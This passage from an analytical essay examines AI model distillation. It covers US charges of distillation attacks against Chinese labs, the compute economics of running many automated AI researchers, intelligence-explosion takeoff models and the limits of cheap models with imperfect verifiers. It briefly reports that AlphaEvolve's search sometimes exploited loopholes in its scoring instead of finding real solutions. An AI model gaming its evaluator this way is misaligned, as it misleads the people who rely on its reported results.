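China rejected the accusations. An embassy spokesman called them a deliberate attack on the country's AI development. The commerce ministry said on September 9 that they had no factual or legal basis and that distillation is a common, neutral technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Beijing also warned of "countermeasures" if the US tried to restrict its models, according to Martindale's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). The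 US agencies agree that distillation is a legitimate technique but object to false accounts, hidden identities and violations of terms of use, so the ministry's defense of the technique doesn't answer the main charge.

### Other ways knowledge spreads between companies

A rival can catch up without training on another company's model outputs. Epoch AI describes how researchers change employers, talk to each other and work out methods from public information. Knowing that something is possible also helps. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, several companies produced their own within months, sometimes with several times less training compute.

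The leaders benefit from these routes too, since they can read DeepSeek's papers and hire people from smaller companies. A follower also needs perhaps three months to run a new training job, and the leaders keep improving during that time. Epoch AI notes that MiniMax and Zhipu AI, the company behind Z.AI, still use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs. These companies therefore still have to do their own research despite copying.

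### How much of the catch-up copying explains

There are good reasons to doubt that copying is the main explanation. Answers without probabilities carry much less information per token than answers with them, and Gudibande and colleagues found that models trained on ChatGPT's answers mostly picked up its style. Chinese developers have also produced their own methods, such as GRPO, the form of reinforcement learning DeepSeek used for R1. Epoch AI cites Lambert's argument that strong reasoning across many kinds of tasks usually requires large-scale reinforcement learning. A company that copies traces still has to build the tasks and run that training.

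SCSP shows the gap between the best American and Chinese models on the Epoch Capabilities Index shrinking from about 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then growing to 9 by November 2025. Most of the narrowing came before the campaigns that the US agencies say Moonshot began in mid-2025 and Alibaba ran late that year, so those campaigns can't explain it. Copying could still have helped these companies keep up afterwards, since the best models kept improving and the companies had far less compute.

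Copying arguably matters because it works best for reasoning and agent skills, where much recent progress has occurred. Ordinary web text has few good examples of these skills, and traces and recorded actions are especially useful for training them. Copying also means that a company with few chips doesn't have to generate the data itself. Developers may get the data indirectly by buying conversations from third parties. Martindale reports concern about such purchases, which are harder to block than direct requests. Once one developer has trained an open-weight model on copied data, others can distil that model without querying the original teacher.

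CNAS adds that successful companies in a fierce market would be making "a remarkable strategic error" if copying brought them no benefit. This is a reason to think copying helps, but it doesn't show how much. Just Security quotes Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, calling distillation "part of the reason" for China's rapid progress. His claim is more modest than the agencies' "core".

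Measuring the effect of copying directly would require training the same model twice, with and without the copied data. CNAS says outsiders have neither the models nor the data, and that a full-scale test would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Comparing finished models doesn't settle the question. Chinese models do relatively well at software and science and worse at abstract puzzles, which could mean that their developers copied the easier skills or chose to work on the more useful ones.

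Epoch AI made the best rough estimate of how much compute distillation saves by comparing models distilled from R1 with other models. Distillation cut the pretraining compute needed several-fold on GPQA Diamond and a hundredfold or more on MATH. Those tests are narrow, and Epoch AI guesses that the saving across a wider range of skills is several-fold, but probably not tenfold. If it were threefold, a company with a tenth of the leaders' compute would perform like one with about a third, which would be a large benefit but would still leave it behind.

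### A company's own students

Restrictions on access slow outsiders but don't limit a company that distils its own model. The owner can also start earlier, because outsiders can't send requests to a model before its release, which can come months after training ends. The owner can distil smaller models during that time, or use a teacher that it never releases.

Their own size and training hold those students back. Hiding traces doesn't change how many facts a small model can store or how well it handles long tasks. So the number of months by which open-weight models trail the frontier is a poor guide to how soon a frontier company could make a cheap version of its best model for its own use.

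## How many automated researchers a compute budget can run

A company's chips can run only so many automated researchers at once:

copies = usable FLOP per second / (FLOP per token × tokens per second for each copy)

Suppose a company has 100,000 chips that can each do 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and it uses 20% of that capacity, or 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second. By the 2N rule, a frontier model with 1 trillion active parameters needs 2 × 10¹² FLOP per token. At 100 tokens per second, each copy needs 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, so the company can run 100,000 copies. A student with 100 billion active parameters needs a tenth as much compute, so the company can run 1 million copies of it.

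### Converting copies into people

Each copy in this example handles 8.6 million tokens in 24 hours. How much human work it does in that time depends on how many tokens it needs per task. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, from October 2025, gives two ways to convert tokens into human work. The first is based on human thinking speed, about 380 words per minute, or roughly 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. The second is based on GPT-5's token use, typically 100,000 to 1 million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour, or 0.8 to 8 million tokens for a human workday. At GPT-5's rate, one copy does the daily work of one to eleven people, on tasks it can do.

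Epoch AI applied both conversions to OpenAI, which it estimated had the equivalent of 480,000 Nvidia H100 chips for inference. It estimated that GPT-5 used 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token and that OpenAI's output was about 19 trillion tokens a day. That came to about 7 million digital workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to 300 million. Much of that range comes from uncertainty about how many tokens equal a day's work.

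### What the distillation itself costs

The company has to train a student before it can run a million copies of it. If a suitable small model already exists, the frontier model could generate 1 trillion tokens of text for the small model to train on once. Generating the text would take 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP and training would take 6 × 10²³, which together would occupy the whole cluster for about 36 hours. A trillion tokens is a generous amount, over 200 times what DeepSeek used for R1's students. Pretraining a new student on the teacher's probabilities for 10 trillion tokens, as in the opening example of distillation, would take 15 days.

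The cluster does no research in the meantime, so the company has to make up the lost work:

payback time = time spent distilling / (gain − 1)

The gain here is the amount of research the students do divided by the amount the frontier model would do on the same chips. With a gain of 10, the company recovers the 36 hours in 4 hours. With a gain of 2, it takes 36 hours, and with a gain of 1.1, it takes 15 days. The compute used for distillation therefore matters little unless the gain is close to 1.

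### Why ten times the copies do less than ten times the work

The tenfold gain assumes that a student needs no more tokens than the frontier model, succeeds as often and uses the chips as efficiently. The table relaxes these assumptions one at a time, with invented but plausible numbers. One unit of chip time is the amount the frontier model uses in one attempt.

| Assumption added | Chip time per success, frontier model | Chip time per success, student | Gain |
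|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.10 | 10 |
| The student uses 1.5 times as many tokens | 1.00 | 0.15 | 6.7 |
| The frontier model succeeds 80% of the time, the student 60% | 1.25 | 0.25 | 5.0 |
| The frontier model checks every attempt, at 5% of the cost of making one | 1.31 | 0.33 | 3.9 |
| Memory cuts the student's throughput to 60% | 1.31 | 0.50 | 2.6 |

Checking takes the same chip time whichever model made the attempt, so it adds 5% to the chip time of a frontier attempt but a third to that of a student's. The table also assumes the checks catch every failure. If some errors get through and cause mistakes in later work, the gain is smaller.

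The last row needs more explanation. To write a token, a chip has to read the model's weights from memory as well as do the arithmetic. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, starts from a simple rule for a single chip:

time per token = the larger of (size of the weights / memory bandwidth) and (2N × batch size / FLOP per second)

The batch size is the number of copies the chip serves at once. The copies share one reading of the weights, so a large batch keeps the arithmetic units busy. But each copy has its own cache of calculations about the text it has processed so far, and the chip has to read each cache separately. A comment on the online post *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)* gives rough figures for Nvidia's H200 chip. The chip does about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and reads 4.8 terabytes per second, and one copy's cache might fill 10 gigabytes.

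Suppose the frontier model's cache is 10 gigabytes and the student's is 6. The cache shrinks less than the weights because its size depends on the number of layers and attention heads and on the length of the text. At 100 tokens per second, each student copy needs 0.6 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth for its cache. If eight chips share the student's weights, stored at 8 bits each, reading the weights takes another 1.25 terabytes per second on every chip. The remaining bandwidth is enough for 5.9 copies per chip, although the chip's arithmetic capacity would allow ten. The frontier model is limited by arithmetic instead. With its weights spread over 64 chips, memory bandwidth would allow three copies per chip, but arithmetic capacity allows only one.

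Better designs can reduce this loss. DeepSeek's models compress the cache so much that, according to Erdil, arithmetic tends to limit them even on long texts. With such a design, the gain would stay near 3.9.

### Diminishing returns to parallel work

Researchers who work in parallel duplicate each other's efforts, and some steps have to wait for others, so economists often assume that progress is proportional to the number of researchers raised to a power below one. Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Forethought, 2025) uses 0.6 for this exponent. It also assumes that thinking and experiments each account for half of software progress. If compute for experiments stays fixed, the exponent for extra copies of an automated researcher falls to 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3.

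| Increase in completed work | Progress with exponent 0.6 | Progress with exponent 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 4.0 times | 2.0 times |
| 3.9 times | 2.3 times | 1.5 times |
| 2.6 times | 1.8 times | 1.3 times |

In the least favourable case, replacing the frontier model with students speeds up research by only a third, and the break-even time for distilling rises from 4 hours to 4.5 days. The frontier model would then be the better choice if the quality of its ideas alone sped up progress by more than a third.

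The supply of experiments can also cap the value of extra copies. If the company can run only enough experiments to keep 200,000 researchers busy, going from 100,000 copies to a million at most doubles its output. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how easily researchers can make up for scarce compute. Their measure, the elasticity of substitution, is above 1 if more labour can readily replace compute and 0 if labour can't replace compute at all.

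Whitfill and Wu got 2.58 when they counted raw compute, but a figure indistinguishable from zero when they counted how many experiments a company could run at the scale of its largest models. They had 27 yearly observations and had to assume that every company's research compute was a third of its training compute. So it remains unclear how tight the cap is.

### More copies or faster ones

A company can also use cheaper tokens to make each researcher faster. In Davidson and Houlden's model, having 30 times as many researchers speeds up software progress 2.8-fold, while having the same researchers think 30 times faster speeds it up 5.5-fold. Faster researchers finish one step before starting the next, so they avoid the penalty for working in parallel.

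Small models have an advantage here because a large model can only run so fast. Splitting a model over more chips reduces the time each chip spends on reading and arithmetic, but the chips have to exchange results several times in every layer. Beyond some number of chips, the extra communication takes more time than the split saves. The table gives the limits from the simplified version of Erdil's model, for H100 chips and short texts.

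| Model | Parameters | Maximum tokens per second | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 966 | 11 |
| Llama 3 70B | 70 billion | 234 | 26 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 148 | 42 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 86 | 79 |

As a rule of thumb, the time per token grows with the square root of the number of parameters. Google's measurements of PaLM models fit this well, at 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token for 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. By this rule, an ordinary model with a trillion parameters would generate only about 60 tokens per second on H100s, so the 100 tokens per second in the main example requires newer chips or a faster design.

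A student a tenth the size of its teacher could therefore run about 3.2 times as fast. Instead of running ten times as many copies at the teacher's speed, the company could run 3.2 times as many at 3.2 times that speed. With Davidson and Houlden's exponents, having ten times as many copies doubles the pace of progress, while having fewer, faster copies raises it 2.5-fold. The real difference is probably smaller, since running a model near its top speed means serving fewer copies at once, which raises the cost of each token. Faster thinking also doesn't shorten the wait for an experiment to finish.

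### How takeoff models count researchers

Several analyses examine whether automated researchers could start a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves its own software faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips. All of them need an estimate of how many researchers there would be, but they differ in how they account for the researchers' ability.

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Eth and Davidson estimate the number at the moment when AI can do all the work of AI researchers. They point out that a company could reuse the chips that trained the model to run it. By the 6ND and 2N rules, and if the chips are used equally well for both, the model's size cancels out:

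copies = 3 × training tokens / (training time in seconds × tokens per second for each copy)

A model trained for 100 days on 10 trillion tokens could then run as about 270,000 copies, each generating 13 tokens (about ten words) per second. This agrees with Eth and Davidson's figure of "hundreds of thousands" for 2025, which they expected to rise to many millions within a few years.

Eth and Davidson count these copies as millions of top researchers by assuming that each one matches a top human. They acknowledge that the first systems might need thousands of seconds of thinking to match one second of an expert's. In that case, 10 million copies would do only as much work as a few thousand people.

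In a toy model of this feedback, every AI writes one paper a month and its ability never changes. The papers make the AIs more efficient, so the same chips can run more of them. Starting with one AI, the first doubling of efficiency takes two papers, or two months. If each further doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If each takes only 1.5 times as many, they take 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months, and the total time converges on 8 months, when the number of AIs becomes infinite. Real progress would hit physical limits first. The toy model amounts to perfect distillation repeated indefinitely, which keeps lowering the cost of running the AIs without reducing their ability.

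Whitfill and Wu build the same assumption into an equation:

copies = software efficiency × inference compute / compute needed for one researcher at the start

In Whitfill and Wu's model, doubling software efficiency doubles the number of automated researchers, each still a perfect substitute for a human one. Whitfill and Wu treat any growth in the AIs' intelligence as optional. Whether progress explodes depends mainly on the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute. An explosion is plausible if researchers can readily make up for scarce compute. Otherwise, it would require each improvement to make the next one easier to find, which Whitfill and Wu consider unlikely.

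Davidson and Houlden simulate how fast progress would be. They start from AI that replaces each researcher at a company with 30 equally able copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. They run the simulation many times, drawing four parameters at random each time.

| Parameter | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to research (r), the doublings of software per doubling of total research effort | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
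| Exponent for extra parallel labour (p) | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of recent AI progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |

They assume that software recently doubled every three months, so with the median speed-up the first doubling takes about 11 days. After that,

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p × (1/r − 1))

Progress accelerates when r is above 1. With the median values, each doubling at first takes about 3% less time than the one before. The simulation lowers r step by step as software approaches its limits, so progress eventually slows. In 57% of the runs, at least three years of AI progress happened within one year, and in 18%, at least ten years of progress did. Davidson and Houlden stress that much of this is based on guesswork.

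They define a doubling of software as any improvement worth as much as running twice as many copies. In principle, this accounts for lost ability, because a student that did worse research would count for less. But their estimate of r starts from data on how quickly the compute needed to reach a fixed image-recognition score fell during training research. If students keep their test scores but lose other abilities, the estimate is too high. Suppose a tenfold fall in cost at a fixed score brought only 2.6 times as much useful work, as in the earlier table. If all software progress were like this, the median r would drop from 1.2 to 0.5. It would stay above 1 only if each tenfold fall in cost brought at least 6.8 times as much useful work. Much software progress improves the frontier model itself, so the actual correction would be smaller.

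In Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, Greenblatt considers software improvements equivalent to ten times more training compute and divides the gain among copies, speed, and ability. Once AI matches top researchers, he guesses that these improvements would bring three times as many copies, 1.25 times the speed, and an increase in ability of about 1.2 standard deviations, measured among people in the same profession. One standard deviation takes someone from the middle of a profession to about the top 16%.

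He starts from 20,000 copies at 50 times human speed, which do as much work as a million researchers. Part of that speed comes from working around the clock, and a factor of two comes from varying the computation per task and handing some work to a cheaper, faster model. After six tenfold improvements, his median estimate for the first year, there would be about 20 million copies at 200 times human speed, each far more capable than any person. He expects companies to run many weaker, cheaper models alongside the best ones, because some work benefits more from parallel effort than from intelligence. He calls the exercise speculative, and the evidence for his ability figure is mostly exam and contest scores.

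### If the cheap copies lag behind the frontier

In the toy model and in Whitfill and Wu's equation, extra copies appear as soon as the software improves. In practice, a company first gets an expensive version of each new ability. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that the cost of a given level of performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. At that rate, a tenfold fall takes 11 months. Some of the fall comes from competition and cheaper hardware.

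A fixed delay would matter a lot during an explosion. If software doubles every 11 days, it doubles 16 times in six months, so the students would be copies of a badly outdated model. But the delay would probably shrink as research speeds up, since making better students is itself AI research. Davidson and Houlden tested a similar delay, the time needed to train each new generation of models. When they let the company use some of its software gains to shorten training, the results barely changed.

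A lag also reduces the range of work the students can do. Tadepalli argues that most of these models wrongly let enough weak researchers replace a strong one, and divides research into tasks instead. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much it does per unit of compute on those tasks. Since a project needs all its tasks done, the ones left to people limit the whole. With an unlimited number of copies,

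maximum research output = human researchers × (share of tasks left to people)^(−1 / (1 − σ))

where σ, set at 0.61, measures how well more work on one task makes up for less on another. If AI can do 90% of the tasks, output can't exceed 366 times that of the human researchers alone. At 80%, the limit is 62 times.

Tadepalli estimates capability from a model's time horizon, defined here as the length of task it completes half the time. The time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli calculates that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that people still do. If a frontier model can do 90% of the tasks, a student three months behind it would therefore manage 81%, and a student six months behind would manage 65%.

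The table shows the results of Tadepalli's formulas for the main example, if the company has 1,000 human researchers and each copy is equivalent to one of them on the tasks it can do.

| AI workforce on the same chips | Share of tasks AI can do | Output, in human researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 frontier copies | 90% | 68,000 |
| 1 million students with no loss of ability | 90% | 207,000 |
| 1 million students, three months behind | 81% | 60,000 |
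| 1 million students, six months behind | 65% | 14,000 |
| Half the chips for each: 49,000 frontier copies and 508,000 students six months behind | 90% | 149,000 |

Running ten times as many copies only triples output, even if the copies lose no ability, because people still do a tenth of the tasks. A workforce made up only of student models loses its advantage if they lag the frontier model by about three months. But a workforce that mixes students with frontier copies produces more than twice the output of the frontier model alone, even when the students are six months behind, because they do the easier tasks and free the frontier copies for the rest.

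These results depend heavily on how research time divides between short and long tasks. At the low end of Tadepalli's range for that parameter, the students six months behind produce 79,000 and slightly outdo the frontier model. The time horizon is also a simplification, since a student may fail at a short task that needs a rare fact.

Tadepalli then asks whether progress would accelerate, which requires both efficiency and capability to more than double each time total research effort doubles. The central estimate is 1.07 doublings for efficiency and 3.45 for capability, and both exceed 1 in 49% of the simulations. Efficiency is the weaker of the two in 80% of them. Distillation mainly improves efficiency, so in this model it helps with the condition more likely to fail, as long as frontier models keep extending the range of tasks AI can do.

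## Whether AI research can be done by distilled models

Tadepalli's mixed workforce beat a workforce of frontier copies alone because the students took over the easier tasks. In research, whether a student can take over a task depends largely on how easily someone can detect a wrong answer. If checking is quick and reliable, a company can let a student try many times and keep whatever works. But one good attempt is worth more than many poor ones if finding a mistake takes a month of experiments.

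| Part of research | How a mistake shows up | Cost of finding it |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a problem | The results turn out not to matter | Often months of work |
| Designing an experiment | The result doesn't answer the question | The compute for the experiment |
| Writing code | Tests fail | Seconds or minutes |
| Running and debugging | The program crashes, or finishes with a wrong number | Little for a crash, possibly a whole experiment for a silent bug |
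| Judging results | A repeat of the experiment gives a different answer | At least one more run |

### Many attempts with a reliable verifier

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky et al., 2024) tested how many more problems a weak model can solve when given repeated attempts. Models had up to 10,000 attempts at each problem, and a problem counted as solved if at least one attempt succeeded. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software faults, an open DeepSeek model fixed 15.9% in one attempt and 56% within 250 attempts. The best system at the time fixed 43% in one attempt.

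The table uses their prices per attempt. It assumes that the cheap model makes every attempt, even after one has succeeded.

| Model | Attempts per fault | Faults fixed | Total cost | Cost per fault fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 1 | 15.9% | $2 | $0.05 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 5 | 29.6% | $11 | $0.12 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 250 | 56% | $540 | $3.21 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 24.0% | $39 | $0.54 |
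| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 | 26.7% | $51 | $0.64 |

Five attempts by the cheap model fixed more faults than one attempt by either expensive model, at less than a third of the cost. Going from 5 to 250 attempts was much less cost-effective, at about $6.70 for each extra fault fixed.

These figures also depend on a verifier, here a set of software tests, to pick out the right attempt. Without one, most of the benefit of extra attempts disappears. On the MATH problems, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model found the right answer at least once for 82.9% of problems in 100 attempts and for 98.4% in 10,000 attempts. When Brown and colleagues chose one answer per problem, by majority vote or with a model trained to score answers, the method that improved most over the same range went from 40.5% to 41.4% correct.

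Which model does better for the same total computation also depends on the task. The 8-billion-parameter Llama solved more problems than the 70-billion-parameter one on three mathematics problem sets, but the larger model almost always did better on competitive programming.

### Searching for better programs

Evolutionary code search extends repeated sampling by letting each attempt improve on earlier ones. In Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a language model proposes changes to a program, and an automatic evaluator scores the result. The system stores the scored programs and includes some of the high-scoring ones in the model's prompt for the next change. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best method, which was 56 years old.

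The system's white paper, *AlphaEvolve*, describes combining two models. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the faster model, supplied many candidates, and Gemini 2.0 Pro supplied occasional better ones. The evaluator tries each candidate on small, easy tests first and passes only promising ones to harder tests, because a full evaluation can take about 100 hours of computation. If a one-hour test eliminates 95% of 1,000 candidates, the whole evaluation takes 6,000 hours instead of 100,000, so poor candidates use much less computation.

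*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), which reports on AlphaEvolve's attempts at 67 mathematical problems, compares an expensive model with one that cost about 15 times less per token read and 30 times less per token written. On a fairly simple problem, the cheap model needed about twice as many calls to beat the best published result, so it was still roughly 7 to 15 times cheaper, and the whole search cost a few dollars. On a harder problem, the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions.

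Some searches that used only expensive models did worse than searches that occasionally called a cheap one. The paper suggests that weaker models help by adding variety, even though their ideas are worse on average.

Good search software can also make up for a weaker model. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system that used a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model to beat AlphaEvolve's published result on packing 32 circles into a square, but only with all of its search methods switched on. However, AlphaEvolve's own results got worse when its developers removed the larger model, according to Graphcore Research's *AlphaEvolve*, a summary of the white paper.

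Google now sells access to AlphaEvolve. An example in Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference* sends about nine in ten calls to a Flash model and the rest to a Pro model. If the price gap between the two were the same as in the mathematics experiments, this mix would cost about 13% to 16% as much as sending every call to the Pro model.

Program search suits cheap models unusually well because a computer can score every candidate. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* found that AlphaEvolve works best when known ideas can be combined to solve a problem, but finding the right combination would take a person too long. The paper describes the system as a poor choice for problems that need a deep new insight.

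### Verifiers that accept wrong answers

Most verifiers make mistakes. Write p for the chance that an attempt is right and f for the chance that the verifier accepts a wrong one. If it always accepts right answers, then

share of accepted answers that are right = p / (p + (1 − p) × f)

| Student's success rate, p | Wrong answers that pass, f | Accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 71% |
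| 20% | 1% | 96% |
| 2% | 10% | 17% |
| 2% | 1% | 67% |

The formula doesn't include the number of attempts, so a student that succeeds 20% of the time, paired with a verifier that passes 10% of wrong answers, can't do better than 71% on such problems, however long it runs. A frontier model that is right 80% of the time on its first attempt does better without a verifier.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this limit in practice. They let models write short Python functions until one passed the ordinary HumanEval tests, then checked the functions with a much larger set of tests. One function that should have returned the positive numbers in a list also turned decimals into whole numbers, but it passed the ordinary tests because they contained only whole numbers. Weaker models more often wrote incorrect functions that passed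 the ordinary tests, and several could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited compute.

Extra attempts can also do harm when some problems are much harder than others. Suppose a student works on 100 problems. It solves half of them 50% of the time and the other half 1% of the time, and the verifier passes 5% of wrong answers.

| Attempts allowed per problem | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Right minus wrong |
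|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 | 4 | 22 |
| 4 | 47 | 11 | 36 |
| 20 | 54 | 32 | 22 |
| Unlimited | 56 | 44 | 12 |

After a few attempts, the student has solved nearly all the easy problems. It uses its remaining attempts on hard ones, where most accepted answers are wrong. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the student should stop after four attempts. When Stroebl and colleagues set the harm of a wrong answer at four times the benefit of a right one, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama and Code Llama models they tested.

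The models were weak by current standards, and a minority of badly tested problems caused much of the effect. Better tests would raise the limit. But automated search is more likely than ordinary use to exploit a verifier's flaws. AlphaEvolve sometimes found loopholes in the scoring instead of real solutions, including loopholes that relied on unreliable answers from cheap models.

### What a successful result costs

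When a verifier is reliable, the simplest way to compare two models is by their cost per success:

cost per success = (cost of an attempt + cost of checking it) / success rate

Suppose a frontier model costs $10 per attempt and succeeds 80% of the time, while a student costs $1 per attempt. The last column gives the student's success rate at which the two cost the same per success. Above that rate, the student is cheaper.

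| Cost of checking one attempt | Frontier model's cost per success | Student's break-even success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $12.50 | 8% |
| $2 | $15.00 | 20% |
| $20 | $37.50 | 56% |
| $100 | $137.50 | 73% |

If checking is free, the student is the better choice even if it fails nine times out of ten. As checking gets more expensive, the student's cheaper attempts save a smaller share of the total cost, so the success rate it needs to break even approaches the frontier model's 80%. Code with a good set of tests belongs near the top of the table, while work that an engineer has to read, or that takes a training run to test, belongs near the bottom.

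Amazon released Ergo, an open-weight model, on December 1, 2026. It passed 65% of the tasks in Amazon's coding test at a tenth of the cost of Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85%, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026). If checking the results costs nothing, Ergo's cost per passed task is 13% of Opus 5.5's.

That average could mean that Ergo solves every task 65% of the time, or that it always solves the same 65% of tasks and never the others. In the second case, more attempts would bring no more successes. A result has a finite cost only if the model can reach it at some level of spending. The Pythia models that Brown and colleagues tested, with up to 12 billion parameters, solved none of the competitive programming problems in 10,000 attempts per problem, so they have no finite cost per success. Estimates of how fast the price of a fixed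 score falls leave out such cases because they cover only scores that a cheaper model has reached.

A company can avoid much of this problem by trying the cheap model first and sending its failures to the expensive one. With Ergo and Opus 5.5, the average cost would be 0.1 + 0.35 × 1 = 0.45 times the cost of using Opus 5.5 for everything. If the tests catch Ergo's failures, the pair would solve at least the 85% that Opus 5.5 solves alone.

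### Long tasks without checks along the way

A verifier at the end of a long task helps little if the student almost never completes the task correctly. Suppose a student gets each step right 97% of the time and a frontier model 99.5% of the time, and the student costs a tenth as much per step. A single mistake ruins the attempt, and nobody notices it until the end.

| Steps before a check | Student's attempts per success | Frontier model's attempts per success | Student's cost relative to the frontier model's |
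|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 0.13 |
| 50 | 4.6 | 1.3 | 0.36 |
| 100 | 21 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 200 | 442 | 2.7 | 16 |

The frontier model becomes the cheaper choice at about 90 steps. The student can still be cheaper on a 200-step task if a test after every ten steps catches its mistakes, which brings its cost back down to 13% of the frontier model's. How a company divides up the work can therefore matter more than how long the work is. Real agents also notice and repair some of their own mistakes, which changes the 90-step threshold, but a student that is worse at noticing them would benefit less.

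Models can differ widely in how well they complete whole projects. In the Remote Labor Index, AI agents attempt real freelance projects, and judges decide whether each result is at least as good as a professional's. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports a score of 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for Opus 5.5. Opus 5.5 scored this low even though it passed 85% of Amazon's coding tasks. The comparison doesn't test distillation, because neither model is a small student. Checking is also expensive, because someone has to examine the finished work.

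### Choosing the next experiment

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how well models choose and interpret experiments, separately from how well they write code. The model under test reads a research problem and describes experiments in words. A second agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code and runs it on a single H100 chip for up to 40 hours. The eight tasks include choosing pretraining data and fine-tuning models. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the details secret so that developers can't train on them.

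They also recruited 24 human experts, at least two per task, who worked with the same coding agent. The main measure compares a model with the best human attempt at each task:

compute multiplier = chip hours the expert needed / chip hours the model needed to reach the same score

The table gives this multiplier and the final score, on a scale where a simple baseline scores 0 and the expert scores 1.

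| Who chose the experiments | Compute multiplier | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.14 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 | 1.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 | 1.13 |
| Best human expert | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 1.01 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.59 | 0.89 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.12 | 0.37 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.09 | 0.23 |

The open-weight models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 finished fairly close to the frontier models but used their experiments much less efficiently. By these figures, Opus 5.5 could match GLM 5.3's final result with about a quarter of the chip time. The best multiplier has recently been doubling every three months, and at that pace the gap is about six months of progress.

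This makes it hard to save money with a weaker model. A full run with Opus 5.5 cost $282, of which up to $100 was for the chip and the rest for tokens. If a shorter run reduces both costs in proportion, Opus 5.5 would reach GLM 5.3's final result for about $72. GLM 5.3 would need the full $100 of chip time, so it would cost more even if its tokens were free. A model with free tokens would need a multiplier of about 0.82 to break even. Frontier experiments use far more than one chip, so tokens are a smaller share of the cost, and the break-even point rises towards the frontier model's own multiplier.

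The 95% intervals are wide, at 1.15 to 4.37 for Opus 5.5 and 0.33 to 1.49 for GLM 5.3, though Jaffe and Sherburn are more confident in the overall trend. They compare two models at the weaker one's final score, which avoids infinite costs but leaves out results that only the stronger model can reach. The table also compares newer models with older or open-weight ones, not students with their teachers. A student trained specifically to choose experiments might do better than GLM 5.3.

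The money saved by using a cheaper model could also be spent on longer thinking. Opus 5.0's multiplier rose from 0.58 at low reasoning effort to 1.29 at the highest. When Jaffe and Sherburn forced it to keep thinking while experiments ran, its results were statistically indistinguishable from those of Opus 5.5, but running it this way cost 42% more in total than using Opus 5.5.

### Judging results without an answer key

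TasteVal's tasks are easier to check than most research, because the software scores every solution on examples like those in the final test. On four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scores and the scoring method. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.06. Both models then made their own tests. Opus 5.0 often built them from public data to approximate the final test. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its training data, and those tests often predicted the final score poorly. With only four tasks, neither fall is statistically significant, but the difference in method matters for students, because a model that makes poor tests can't use them to filter its own attempts.

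Even the frontier models had trouble telling a real improvement from luck. The best human experts first measured how much a score varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. Trying many variants and keeping the best score makes it more likely that luck will be mistaken for improvement. If 20 useless changes each have a 5% chance of looking like an improvement, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. A cheap model can propose the 20 changes, but ruling out the useless ones still requires paying for repeat runs.

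A researcher who can predict an experiment's result doesn't need to run it. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from their descriptions and the earlier results. The best models' error is about halfway between the error from repeating the last score and the lowest error that random variation allows. Predictions this rough can help rank experiments but can't replace them.

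### Choosing what to work on

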